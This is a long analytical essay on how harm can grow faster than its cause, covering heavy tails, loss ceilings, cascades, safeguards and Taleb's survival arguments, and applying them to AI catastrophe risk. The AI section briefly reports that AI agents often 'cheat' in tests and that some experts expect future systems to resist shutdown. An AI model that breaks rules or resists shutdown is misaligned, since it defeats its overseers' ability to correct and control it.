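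In the model, the state x moves like a ball rolling in a landscape V(x; s), where s is the stressor and the bottoms of the valleys are the stable states. When s is below a threshold t, there is a valley near x = 0, the safe state. Once s passes t, this valley disappears and the ball rolls to a distant state. The loss Y is zero below the threshold and a function g of the new state above it, for instance the p-th power of that state's distance from zero. The stressor fluctuates at random and has a positive probability density around t.

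Perrier's theorem has two parts. It assumes an offset η(y) that shrinks to zero as y grows, such that for large y

P(Y > y) = P(s ≥ t + η(y)).

Perrier therefore concludes that bounding the chance of a very large loss is effectively the same as bounding the chance of crossing the threshold. In the second part, Perrier adds that if the jump scales like a power of s − t, the loss has a "Pareto-like" (power-law) tail.

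The proof of the first part assumes that x goes to infinity as s falls to t. The loss is then largest just above the threshold and falls as s rises further. A loss above y therefore requires t < s < t + η(y), so the inequality in the theorem is reversed. Suppose s is uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold is 0.9 and the loss above it is 1/(s − 0.9). The loss exceeds 1,000 when s is less than 0.001 above the threshold, which has a probability of 0.1%, but the theorem's formula gives 9.9%. As y grows, the formula's result approaches 10%, the whole probability of crossing the threshold, which would mean a 10% chance of an infinite loss.

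With the inequality corrected, the heavy tail does follow. Let the loss just above the threshold be C(s − t)^(−k), where k is the exponent of the blow-up in x multiplied by p. If f(t) is the density of the stressor at the threshold, then for large y

P(Y > y) ≈ f(t) · (C/y)^(1/k).

This is a power law with tail index 1/k, even if s has a narrow range. Perrier also matches the loss to a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard formula for losses above a high cut-off. The distribution's shape parameter ξ is the reciprocal of the tail index, so here it should equal k, but Perrier sets it to 1/k. If k is 1/2, the correct tail index is 2 and the mean is finite, but Perrier's value implies a tail index of 1/2 and an infinite mean.

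The paper's working example, by contrast, uses the landscape V(x; s) = x³ − sx, a "fold" in the mathematics of catastrophe theory. The slope, 3x² − s, is zero at x = √(s/3) and x = −√(s/3), and only the positive solution is a valley. This stable state starts at zero when s is zero and grows with the square root of s, so it doesn't blow up. A loss above y requires s to exceed t plus a constant times y^(1/k), with k equal to p/2. This offset grows with y, whereas the theorem requires it to shrink.

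In the fold, the tail of the loss depends on the tail of the stressor. If s is normal, the loss is heavy-tailed only when k is above 2, so harm has to grow faster than x⁴. If s is exponential, k has to be above 1, so harm has to grow faster than x². Neither case gives a power law. If s follows a power law with index a, the loss follows one with index a/k. Perrier allows that "various tail decays may be possible" depending on the stressor, but the theorem states the power-law result without that condition. In catastrophe theory, the fold's formula approximates a system near its threshold, but a very large loss in this version requires s to be far above the threshold, where the square-root rule may no longer hold.

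The fold also doesn't match Perrier's set-up. When s is negative, the landscape x³ − sx has no valleys, so the system has no safe state below the threshold. A landscape needs a higher power of x to have both a safe valley that disappears and a second valley to land in. One example is V(x; s) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − sx. As s rises past about 0.385, the valley at x = −0.58 disappears and the state makes a finite jump to the other valley, at x = 1.15. As s rises further, the state moves slowly, eventually growing like the cube root of s.

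If every crossing causes a loss of at least J, and there is no loss without a crossing, then for any y below J the chance of a loss above y equals the chance of crossing, so Perrier's claim that the two probabilities coincide is exactly right. But the loss has a block of probability at or just above J, and beyond J the cube-root response makes the loss's tail thinner than the stressor's. A sudden jump can therefore be catastrophic without producing a power law.

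Perrier's practical advice to keep s away from t still holds after the corrections. In every version of the model, a large loss requires a crossing, so the probability of crossing is an upper limit on the probability of a large loss. Keeping s away from t lowers that limit, whatever the shape of the tail. Following the advice requires identifying s and t for a real system, but Perrier calls the loss model a toy and does not apply it to data from any AI system.

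### Why the ceiling matters

A death toll has an upper limit, so all its moments are finite and none of these power laws can describe it all the way to that limit. Taleb and West also argue that an S-shaped response always makes the outcome thinner-tailed than the stressor, because the response is bounded. This is strictly correct, but the thinning may appear only near the limit.

An S-shaped harm function with ceiling M shows where it appears. Let harm be M/(1 + e^(−b(x − c))), where c is the stressor level at which harm reaches half the ceiling, and let the stressor be exponential with rate λ. Solving for the stressor gives

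P(Y > y) = e^(−λc) · ((M − y)/y)^(λ/b).

When y is far below M, this is almost exactly a power law with index λ/b. The chance of a loss above y is the pure power law's chance multiplied by (1 − y/M)^(λ/b). With an index of 1, it is 10% lower at a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at half the ceiling. If the ceiling is 8 billion deaths, the S-shape makes almost no difference to the chance of a disaster that kills at least 80 million people. In this example, the bounded loss is far more prone to extremes than the thin-tailed stressor over nearly the whole range.

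The ceiling does make a large difference to the average. Take events that kill at least 1,000 people, with a power law for the death toll that stops at 8 billion, roughly the world's population. The average toll depends on the index as follows, with a ceiling of 80 million for comparison:

| Tail index | Average deaths, ceiling of 80 million | Average deaths, ceiling of 8 billion | Share of the 8-billion average from events above 1 billion |
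|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Under 0.001% |
| 1 | 11,300 | 15,900 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 283,000 | 2.8 million | 65% |

At a tail index of 2, raising the ceiling a hundredfold barely changes the average. At 1, the average is about 1,000 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the ceiling and the floor, so it rises by about 40%. At 0.5, the average is the square root of the floor times the ceiling, so it rises tenfold. With the higher ceiling, about one event in 1,500 then kills more than a billion people, and these events account for almost two thirds of the average. A data set of a few hundred events would probably contain none of them.

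Some researchers keep the infinite mean anyway. Chen and Wang accept that financial losses are bounded but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and they warn that imposing a bound can give "varying or even misleading results". This is reasonable for describing observed losses, but anyone who needs an expected number of deaths has to choose a ceiling and how the distribution reaches it.

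### Three ways to impose a ceiling

Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, distinguish three ways to impose a ceiling. Hard truncation, which the table uses, discards everything above the ceiling and scales up the remaining probabilities so they sum to one. A second method moves all the probability above the ceiling to the ceiling itself, so every event that would have killed more than 8 billion people is treated as killing exactly 8 billion. Taleb and Cirillo prefer the third, a smooth transformation, because truncation makes the density drop suddenly to zero at the ceiling.

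Their method starts by stretching the bounded loss Y, which lies between a floor L and a ceiling M, into an unbounded variable Z:

Z = L − M · log((M − Y)/(M − L)).

The floor stays where it is and the ceiling moves to infinity. Small losses hardly change. With a ceiling of 8 billion, a toll of 80 million becomes 80.4 million, but 4 billion becomes 5.5 billion and 7.92 billion becomes about 37 billion. Since Z has no upper limit, a researcher can properly fit a heavy-tailed distribution to it. Taleb and Cirillo recommend a generalized Pareto distribution above a high threshold. Reversing the transformation then gives the distribution of Y, with a finite mean that they call the "shadow mean", because it is not visible in the data. If the fit holds from L upwards, with tail index α and scale σ, the shadow mean is

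E[Y] = L + (M − L) · e^q · q^α · Γ(1 − α, q), where q = ασ/M.

Γ(1 − α, q) is the area under the curve u^(−α)e^(−u) from q to infinity. For the power law from 1,000 to 8 billion deaths with an index of 0.5, the formula gives a mean of about 5.0 million deaths, compared with 2.8 million for hard truncation and 5.7 million for the lump. With the same index in both calculations, truncation therefore gives a lower mean than Taleb and Cirillo's method, although they write that it gives a higher one, particularly when α is below 1. Truncation spreads the excess probability over all sizes in proportion to how likely they already are, so most of it goes to small events, whereas the other two methods leave it near the maximum.

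At an index of 1, the three averages lie between about 15,900 and 16,900, so the treatment of the ceiling hardly matters. Even at 0.5 they differ only by a factor of two, while lowering the index from 1 to 0.5 raises the truncated average almost 180-fold. Errors in estimating the index therefore matter much more than how the ceiling is treated. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the smooth method to pandemics, with the world's population as the ceiling. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies it to wars and warns that the resulting standard deviations are finite but unreliable.

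The smooth method assumes that the largest possible loss is the far end of a continuous range, so the probability of exceeding a given loss falls to zero as that loss approaches the ceiling. For extinction, a lump of probability at the ceiling may be more realistic, since a process that kills nearly everyone may not stop short of the last few. If the lump comes from cutting off a power law, the index determines its size. With an index of 0.5, about one event in 2,800 falls in the lump, and these events account for half of the average loss of 5.7 million deaths. But a separate mechanism, such as the finite jump in the corrected version of Perrier's model, could create a lump of any size. An extra 1 in 1,000 chance that an event kills everyone would add about 8 million expected deaths per event, whatever distribution the smaller events followed.

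Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study a related problem for groups of AI agents that all run on the same model. A fault in that model hits all the agents together, so adding more agents doesn't spread the risk. They prove that the group's expected shortfall, the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases, can't fall below a fixed floor however large the group becomes. In the simplest version, a shared fault with a 1% probability causes the largest possible loss. The average over the worst 1% of cases then equals that maximum, whether the other losses are thin-tailed or follow a power law. Their numerical parameters are illustrative, and they leave calibration to real data as an open problem.

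## How do interactions in a complex system make harm grow faster than its cause?

A system can respond convexly to stress even if none of its parts does, because the parts affect one another. Each new part can interact with every existing part. A stressor that weakens several safeguards at once makes it much more likely that all of them fail. One failure can set off others, and enough stress can push the whole system into a different state. Other mechanisms slow the growth of harm, so we can't tell from complexity alone whether the harm function is convex or concave.

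### Possible interactions

A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 20 parts make 190, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. The number of larger groups grows faster. Doubling from ten parts to 20 raises the number of groups of four from 210 to 4,845.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant resulted from four failures combined. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, three of the four had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half the core melted. Perrow calls a system interactively complex if failures can combine in ways its designers did not foresee, and tightly coupled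 if it has so little slack that failures spread before anyone can intervene. He considers accidents in a system with both properties "normal", meaning inevitable even if rare.

The number of pairs is an upper limit on pairwise interactions, because many parts never affect each other. On an assembly line where each station affects only its neighbours, 10 stations have 9 links and 20 have 19, so doubling the stations roughly doubles the links. A university has many unplanned interactions but enough slack to absorb them. Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, so his theory doesn't give the number of harmful interactions in any of them.

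The probability of an accident eventually levels off, even when every pair of parts can interact. If each pair independently has a 0.1% chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is 4.4% with 10 parts, 17% with 20, 54% with 40 and 96% with 80. The risk almost quadruples with the first doubling of parts but less than doubles with the last. The expected number of accidents, however, keeps growing with the number of pairs.

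Without interactions, the probability of system failure rises along a concave curve from the start as components are added. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim considers a system that needs all its components to work. If component i fails with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ), where ∏ is the product over all components. If each component has a 1% chance of failing, the system's chance is 9.6% with 10 components and 18.2% with 20. Manheim rightly points out that this is far above the failure rate of a single component, but doubling the number of components slightly less than doubles the system's chance of failing.

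### Safeguards

If three independent safeguards each fail with probability p, all three fail with probability p³. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies the joint probability by eight, from 0.1% to 0.8%. Uncertainty about p also raises the joint probability. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the joint probability averages 1.4%, compared with 0.8% if p is known to be 0.2.

The acceleration depends on a stressor that weakens all the safeguards, such as pressure to keep production going. If the failure probability p doubles for just one safeguard, the probability that they all fail only doubles.

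Multiplication also helps explain why catastrophes are rare. After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None led to a comparable disaster, because other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind direction or an unwarned population nearby, were missing. A change that makes several of these conditions more common at once would therefore raise the risk steeply.

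Safeguards often don't fail independently. Suppose a shared fault has a 1% chance of disabling all three safeguards, and otherwise each fails independently with probability p. The chance that all three fail is then 1.1% at p = 0.1 and 1.8% at p = 0.2. The shared fault makes the system much more dangerous, but doubling p raises the risk by only 63%. A system can therefore become riskier while its response to a particular stressor becomes less convex.

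Manheim cites car manufacturers that had tried to protect their supply chains. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down. Technical backups that are nearly identical to the systems they replace have a similar weakness.

Adding safeguards can also create new interactions. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system contributed to the meltdown. Collins's *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents* quotes a passage in which Perrow imagines designers adding a fire alarm after an accident, which allows "three more unexpected interactions". Adding one part to a 20-part system creates 20 new possible pairs. If each safeguard fails independently with probability 0.1, adding a fourth cuts the joint failure probability from 0.1% to 0.01%, so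 it does net harm only if it adds more than 0.09 percentage points of new risk.

### Cascades

In a cascade, each failure triggers m others on average. One initial failure leads to m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

In a branching process, each element independently produces a random number of others. If that number averages m, the expected total, counting the first element, is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) recounts that Francis Galton posed the problem in the nineteenth century to study the extinction of prominent families, and that scientists at Los Alamos used the same mathematics for neutrons in a chain reaction.

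The stressor in this harm function is m, the strength of the coupling between parts. If the cascades stay separate, harm is linear rather than convex in the number of initial failures. At m = 0.9, one initial failure leads to 10 failures on average, and ten lead to 100.

Uncertainty about m has a large effect on the estimate. Suppose m is 0.5 or 0.98 with equal chance. The expected sizes are 2 and 50, which average 26. At the average m of 0.74, the expected size is only 3.8, so the convexity bias is about 22.

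Almost all of the average of 26 comes from the upper value of m. Raising that value from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the expected size from 26 to 51. If m is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected size is infinite, because the reciprocal of a uniform random number between 0 and 1 has an infinite mean.

### How cascade sizes are distributed

Corral and Font-Clos also derive the distribution of sizes for a model that the seismologist Michio Otsuka proposed for earthquakes. Each failure has two chances to trigger another, and each chance succeeds with probability m/2. For large s, the probability of exactly s failures is proportional to

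s^(−3/2) · e^(−s/ξ).

The size ξ marks where large cascades start to become exponentially rare. Near m = 1 it is about 1/(1 − m)², the square of the average size. The model gives these figures:

| m | Average size | Cut-off ξ | Chance of more than 100 failures | Chance of more than 10,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | About 1 in 10^15 | Negligible |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 1.2% | Negligible |
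| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 9.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | Infinite | None | 11% | 1.1% |

At m = 1 the exponential factor disappears and the sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 1/2. One mechanism can therefore make average harm convex in m and losses at m = 1 heavy-tailed. For any fixed m below 1 the tail is formally thin, however steeply average harm rises. But at m = 0.99 this matters little in practice, because the distribution looks like a power law up to thousands of failures.

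When m is above 1, some cascades never stop by themselves. In Otsuka's model this happens to about 4% of cascades at m = 1.01 and 33% at m = 1.1. In a finite system, they run until few parts remain. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the resulting two-humped distribution, with many small cascades and a separate group of very large ones. Because the second group is concentrated near the maximum possible size, a power law fitted to the small cascades would not predict how likely those very large cascades are.

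A power law requires m to be almost exactly 1, which seems an unlikely coincidence. Corral and Font-Clos describe a feedback that could explain it. In a model by Zapperi and colleagues, m rises a little after each cascade that dies out early and falls after each one that passes too much activity to the edge of the system, so m moves towards 1. In earthquakes, the slow movement of tectonic plates could raise m. Corral and Font-Clos say that nobody has observed the underlying transition in earthquakes, although researchers have found one in rainfall.

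### Thresholds

A system may absorb a stressor with little harm until the stressor passes a threshold. Suppose a failed bank's creditors share its losses equally, and each can absorb a loss of 3. With two creditors, a loss of 10 costs each 5 and both fail. With five creditors, it costs each 2 and all survive. A loss of 20 costs each of the five creditors 4 and all five fail, while the smaller network would still have only two failures. The extra links prevent harm from moderate shocks and increase it from large ones.

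*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) reports that when shocks are mostly small, the most resilient network is one in which every bank has equal links to all the others. *Network Sensitivity of Systemic Risk* (2018) summarises a related result by Gai and Kapadia for randomly connected banks. Losses from contagion keep growing as links are added, but contagion is most likely at an intermediate density of links, so adding links beyond that density makes it rarer and more severe. Economists call such networks "robust-yet-fragile".

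Some systems also stay in the new state after the stress has eased. *Systemic risk in dynamical networks with stochastic failure criterion* (2014) describes finance as flipping between a mainly stable and a mainly unstable phase, with a war or the bankruptcy of a huge bank as a possible trigger. The corrected version of Perrier's model, which has a two-valley landscape, has the same property. Once the stressor s has passed 0.385 and the state has jumped to the second valley, lowering s to 0.38 doesn't undo the jump, because the second valley disappears only when s falls below −0.385. Between these thresholds, harm depends on the system's history as well as on the current stress, so no single function H(s) describes it.

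### From local harm to systemic harm

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Taleb and colleagues, uses interdependence to explain how local harm becomes systemic. The central limit theorem makes the total of many variations thin-tailed if their effects are local and independent, but if the effects depend on one another, a local shock can cascade into a global one. The main example is the 2008 financial crisis, which followed decades of calm that had hidden the growing links between firms.

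Dependence between failures can make large losses much more likely without changing the average loss. If each of 100 units fails independently with a probability of 1%, one fails on average, and the chance of ten or more failures is about 1 in 13 million. If the units instead share a fault that has a 1% chance of making all 100 fail together, the average is still one, but the chance of ten or more failures rises to 1%. A cascade is worse because it also causes failures that would not otherwise have happened.

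The argument is too strong as a general rule. The total of independent losses is heavy-tailed if the individual losses are, and dependent failures can have a thin tail, as in a cascade with m = 0.5. To show that a system has heavy-tailed losses, Taleb and colleagues would need to show how strongly failures spread in it, not just that they can spread.

Manheim proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systemic fragility will increase until a shock sufficient to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. This extends the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which some future technology by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim argues that even harmless technologies could cause collapse as they accumulate.

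His economic argument is that the worst a failure can do to a firm is put it out of business, so the firm underinvests in protecting everyone else. Moderate investment in reliability can then make matters worse, because failures become rare enough for society to build ever more complex systems before the next one. By the time a failure exposes the problem, the older equipment and skills may be gone.

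Collapse also requires that society can't replace the complex systems with simpler ones, and that failures either trigger one another or share a single cause. Manheim lists further assumptions on which the hypothesis depends: at least one critical system keeps favouring efficiency over resilience, economic growth doesn't create enough abundance to make robustness affordable, and some fragility remains hard to find. His examples make these conditions plausible. For instance, research on several industries found that 12% to 13% of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same second-tier suppliers. But evidence of shared dependence at one point in time doesn't establish that m is rising, let alone that it will pass 1.

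### What slows harm down

Power grids have equipment that disconnects faulty lines within a minute. *The statistical spread of transmission outages* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) groups connected lines that failed within the same minute in two North American networks. In both, 93% of the groups contained a single line, and 1% to 2% contained three or more. The 7,362 groups in the New York data averaged 1.09 lines, which would imply an m of about 0.08 if every group were a simple cascade.

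The tail is heavier than Otsuka's model predicts. With m = 0.08, the model would produce a group of six or more lines about once in 90,000 cases, but New York had two in 7,362. Dobson and colleagues fit the sizes with a power law whose tail index is about 3.1. Some large groups may come from one outside event that hits many lines at once, as an earthquake did in the other network, rather than from one line bringing down the next. Either way, damping can stop nearly every failure from spreading and still leave a heavy tail. The index is much higher than the 1/2 of a critical cascade, and because it is above 1, the mean is finite.

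Redundancy works best when the backups differ. Manheim contrasts machines with ecosystems, where several species can fill the same role and are less likely to fail for the same reason. He observes that computer networks are also robust, but because engineers designed them to tolerate the faults they expected.

Saturation limits every cascade in a finite system, because failed parts can't fail again. In a large system where failures spread at random, a cascade that takes off eventually reaches about 18% of the parts at m = 1.1, 58% at 1.5, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3, where m is the average number of further failures each failure causes early on. Above m = 1, each equal increase in m adds less to this share, so the response is concave.

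According to *Accidents, Normal*, almost all systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have since adapted by becoming simpler or more loosely coupled. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. *Accidents, Normal* also argues that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster were not system accidents in Perrow's sense, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. That weakens the case for treating unforeseeable interactions as the main source of disasters. High Reliability Theory, a rival to Perrow's theory, stresses training and learning from experience. Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found High Reliability Theory weaker.

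Isolating parts of a system limits the damage. Dividing 100 parts into ten separate groups of ten reduces the possible pairs from 4,950 to 450 and confines any cascade to ten parts. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 after what ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls "a combination of many interacting factors" in *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The cascade lasted about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Apart from a brief disruption in south-west France, the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance.

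### Telling the two kinds of system apart

If past cascades have an average size of S, then m is estimated as 1 − 1/S. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity*, applied a version of this method to monkeypox in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1980 to 1984. They estimated that each human case infected 0.30 others on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.42. Contact tracing gave the same estimate and interval. The data also contained fewer long chains than the model predicted, possibly because infections ran out of susceptible people nearby, which would be a sign of saturation.

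The method is much less informative near m = 1, where the average depends on rare, very large cascades. In Otsuka's model, 52% of cascades involve four failures or fewer at m = 0.99, and 51% do at m = 1. A record of small incidents can therefore show that a system is far from the critical point, but it gives little information about how close a nearly critical system is.

A power law in the data doesn't establish that m is 1 either, because a cascade's cost can inherit a power law from its inputs, such as the sizes of the cities that a power grid serves. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2026) proves this, under certain conditions, for systems in which overloaded links fail and push their load onto others. If the cost grows with the δ-th power of the inputs, the tail index α becomes α/δ, as with any power-law stressor. In such cascades, the largest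 costs typically occur when one input is far larger than the others, which investigators can check. More capacity makes large events less frequent but generally leaves the tail index unchanged.

The estimate of m must also come from the conditions being modelled. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) cites work suggesting that blackout sizes follow a power law at a critical level of load, so a grid that is safe on an ordinary day may not be safe on a busy one. Suppose m is 0.5 for 99% of initial failures and 0.98 for the 1% that happen under heavy load. Cascades average about 2.5 failures over the whole record, which implies an m of about 0.6, but they average 50 under heavy load.

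## Is ignorance of the interactions a reason to assume convex harm?

Nobody knows how strongly failures would spread among advanced AI systems, and nobody can run the detection test for convexity on AI that doesn't exist yet. Taleb and his co-authors give two arguments for expecting accelerating harm without a model, one based on the fact that an object has survived and the other on the fact that a system already works. They developed both for things like coffee cups and ecosystems, and both are weaker when applied to AI.

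### The survival argument

A person can jump one millimetre thousands of times but may not survive a single jump from thirty feet, or about 9,100 millimetres. If harm were proportional to height, 9,100 one-millimetre jumps would do as much damage as the thirty-foot jump, and Taleb and Douady conclude that pacing around a living room would then kill a person within hours. Since people survive, harm must grow faster than height. Likewise, if a coffee cup has survived years of small knocks, the harm to it must grow faster than the size of the knock.

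The argument has three stated premises:

1. Small shocks are far more frequent than large ones.
2. If harm were proportional to the size of the shock, the small ones would already have destroyed the object.
3. The object still exists.

The first premise has to be stronger than it looks, because small shocks must outnumber large ones by a factor greater than the ratio of their sizes. Taleb and Douady's example from finance meets this condition. Market moves of 10% are only 100 times as large as moves of 0.1%, but the smaller moves are at least 10,000 times as common. If harm were proportional to size, the small moves would therefore do at least 100 times as much damage in total.

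Their earthquake example meets the condition only if magnitude is the stressor. They count about 3 million quakes a year below magnitude 2, all harmless, and infer that harm must accelerate. A magnitude 6 quake releases about a million times as much energy as a magnitude 2 quake, so those 3 million quakes together release at most about as much energy as three quakes of magnitude 6. The world survives more than three of those in an ordinary year, so harm proportional to energy is compatible with survival. Under a power law, small shocks dominate the total only if the tail index is above 1, and for earthquake energy it is below 1.

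The second premise assumes that damage accumulates, which is true of a cup but not always of a person, because people heal. Suppose a body can repair 10 units of damage a day. Lasting harm is then zero up to 10 units a day and rises in a straight line after that, which is a convex function. Harm is therefore still convex, but in the total damage in a day rather than the size of one shock. A hundred small shocks in one day could be as bad as one large shock, and having survived them over a year would be little evidence that a person could survive them in a day.

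The argument also assumes, without stating it, that a large shock would destroy the object. Let B be the damage that destroys it, and suppose it has survived N shocks of equal size. Each shock then did less than B/N. If harm is proportional, a shock n times as large does less than nB/N, which is below B whenever n is smaller than N. For example, if the object has survived 10,000 small knocks, a knock 1,000 times as large would do less than a tenth of the fatal damage. Surviving small shocks therefore isn't enough to distinguish an object that breaks suddenly from one that is tough. The inference works for people because we already know that a thirty-foot fall can kill.

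### Applying it to AI

For AI, the unstated premise is the point in dispute. If some AI event could kill billions of people, and if minor AI incidents are smaller doses of the same stressor, then thousands of survived incidents would imply that harm accelerates somewhere in between. Someone who already accepts both conditions can use this argument to infer the shape of the harm function, but a sceptic can reply that we would see the same incidents if AI's harms stayed modest.

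It is also unclear what the stressor is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed. He objects that "AI" is too imprecise a term to serve as the hazard. The survival argument has the same problem because it requires a count of shocks of different sizes. The capability of the best AI model doesn't provide that count, because it is a level that rises over time and society meets each new level for the first time. Ranking AI incidents by the damage they did doesn't help either, because harm would then be its own stressor and the harm function would be a straight line by definition. A usable stressor, such as the number of computers that a faulty AI agent can reach, has to be measurable separately from the damage.

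Minor incidents and a catastrophe may not lie on one scale. *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (Davila Montenegro, 2026) points out that a major cyberattack, the collapse of institutions and human extinction are different outcomes, and that evidence about the first can't establish the probability of the last. For extinction to happen, developers would have to build a dangerous capability, somebody would have to deploy it, and it would have to defeat the safeguards and then kill everyone. Each step needs its own argument. A chatbot inventing a refund policy is not a small step in this sequence, and repeating that error many times would not lead to extinction.

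Some incidents look like smaller versions of the feared event. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* notes that AI agents fairly often "cheat" and do things their developers didn't intend. An agent that breaks a rule in a test might differ from one that breaks a rule while running a power grid mainly in what it can affect. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* reports warnings that companies could connect AI to power grids, stock markets and weapons. It adds that companies can now shut off a system that goes rogue, but that some experts expect future systems to resist being shut off.

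If those experts are right, present incidents are mild partly because shutdown still works, and harm would jump once it stopped working. That is a good reason to expect convexity, but it depends on a specific mechanism, which researchers can study by testing whether systems resist shutdown. The number of incidents society has survived adds little further evidence for convexity.

A new technology also has hardly any survival record, so columnists have used the records of other technologies and threats instead. A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives argued that the printing press and electricity were also open to misuse, and that stopping or slowing either would have been a mistake. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, expresses a little scepticism about the new warnings because its writer has lived through predictions of nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate collapse. The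 writer became less sceptical after looking into how AI could cause extinction.

Taleb and Douady infer from survival that large shocks must be disproportionately dangerous, because the small ones were harmless, whereas these columnists infer that the next large threat is probably less dangerous than people fear, because the earlier ones passed. The columnists' inference requires AI to resemble the earlier threats, which is again the point in dispute. It is also subject to survivorship bias, since people can only look back on past threats if their civilisation survived them.

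AI's own record is too short to settle the matter. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% each year, there would still have been a 66% chance of seeing none in that time.

### Disturbing a system that already works

Taleb's other argument is that most unknown changes to a system tuned by long trial and error should make it worse. Genetic Literacy Project's *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb warns of unpredictable dangers from GMOs* (2014) reports that Taleb and his co-authors apply a version of this argument to genetically modified organisms (GMOs), calling top-down changes "categorically and statistically different" from bottom-up ones. Taleb told the podcaster Ferriss, in *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson*, that selective breeding is slow, whereas genetic modification skips many steps at once.

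In his interview with Walker, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb gives Mao's campaign to kill China's sparrows as an example of a disturbed system. The sparrows had been eating insects, which multiplied once the birds were killed, and Taleb blames the campaign for the famine that followed. Other policies, such as the seizure of grain, also contributed, but the example shows how a planner can remove a protection without knowing it exists.

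A small model shows what the argument implies about convexity. Let harm be the square of a system's distance d from its best possible state, and let an unknown change move the system by r, with equal chances of moving towards that state or away from it. The average harm afterwards is

½[(d − r)² + (d + r)²] = d² + r².

The change adds r² to the harm on average, so doubling its size quadruples the expected damage. A change smaller than 2d has an even chance of helping. A larger one does harm in either direction, because even a move the right way overshoots the best state and ends up farther from it than before. Expected harm is therefore convex in the size of the change when the direction is unknown and harm rises at an increasing rate away from the best state.

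This result depends on the assumption that harm is proportional to squared distance. That is reasonable near an optimum, because the slope of a smooth function is zero at the optimum and curvature dominates nearby. It doesn't hold for very large changes, since a system that is already wrecked can't get much worse.

The model also assumes that people pick the direction at random. If the system is 10 units from its best state and developers choose the right direction three times out of four, a step of 1 lowers average harm from 100 to 91. An ecosystem that has evolved over millions of years may be close to its best state, where random changes do harm, but human society still loses millions of people a year to diseases that better technology could prevent. Developers also choose changes they expect to help, although their judgement may be worse for very capable AI than for a new drug.

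Taleb made a comparison of this kind when he told Ferriss that he supported COVID-19 vaccination because the vaccine was much less risky than the disease. Commenters on Andrew Gelman's blog (2015) object that Taleb's precautionary principle leaves out the harm from not acting. One cites the psychologist Jon Baron's view that the principle reflects omission bias, the habit of judging harm from action more severely than harm from inaction. The same commenter questions Taleb's premise that the harm from GMOs could be infinite while the benefits are bounded. For AI, too, unknown benefits may be as large as unknown harms.

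### Unknown interactions can damp harm

Planners overlooked a damping interaction, in which the sparrows kept the insects in check. Damping also stops most line failures in power grids from spreading. Without knowing how the parts of a system interact, we can't tell whether the interactions amplify or damp harm, so we can't infer from ignorance alone whether harm is convex or concave.

Giving amplifying and damping interactions equal weight doesn't settle whether harm is convex, because the answer depends on what "equal" means. Suppose that each unknown interaction is equally likely to double the harm or halve it. On average, one interaction then multiplies harm by 1.25, the midpoint of 2 and ½. Ten independent interactions multiply expected harm by about 9, and twenty by about 87, while the median harm doesn't change. Expected harm is therefore convex in the number of interactions.

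If each interaction is instead equally likely to raise harm by half or cut it by half, the average multiplier is 1, so expected harm stays the same however many interactions there are, and the median falls. If each interaction adds or removes a fixed amount with equal chance, expected harm also stays the same, at least until harm reaches zero and can't fall further. These two assumptions treat increases and decreases evenly, as the first one did, but only the first one gives convex expected harm. Choosing among them requires knowing how the interactions work, and we treated the two directions evenly because we didn't know that.

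Accident records can't easily show whether interactions more often amplify faults or contain them. Investigators write reports on interactions that turned a small fault into a disaster, but they seldom hear of the ones that stopped a fault from spreading, so the records make amplification look more common than it is.

### Between "it will be fine" and "it will be a disaster"

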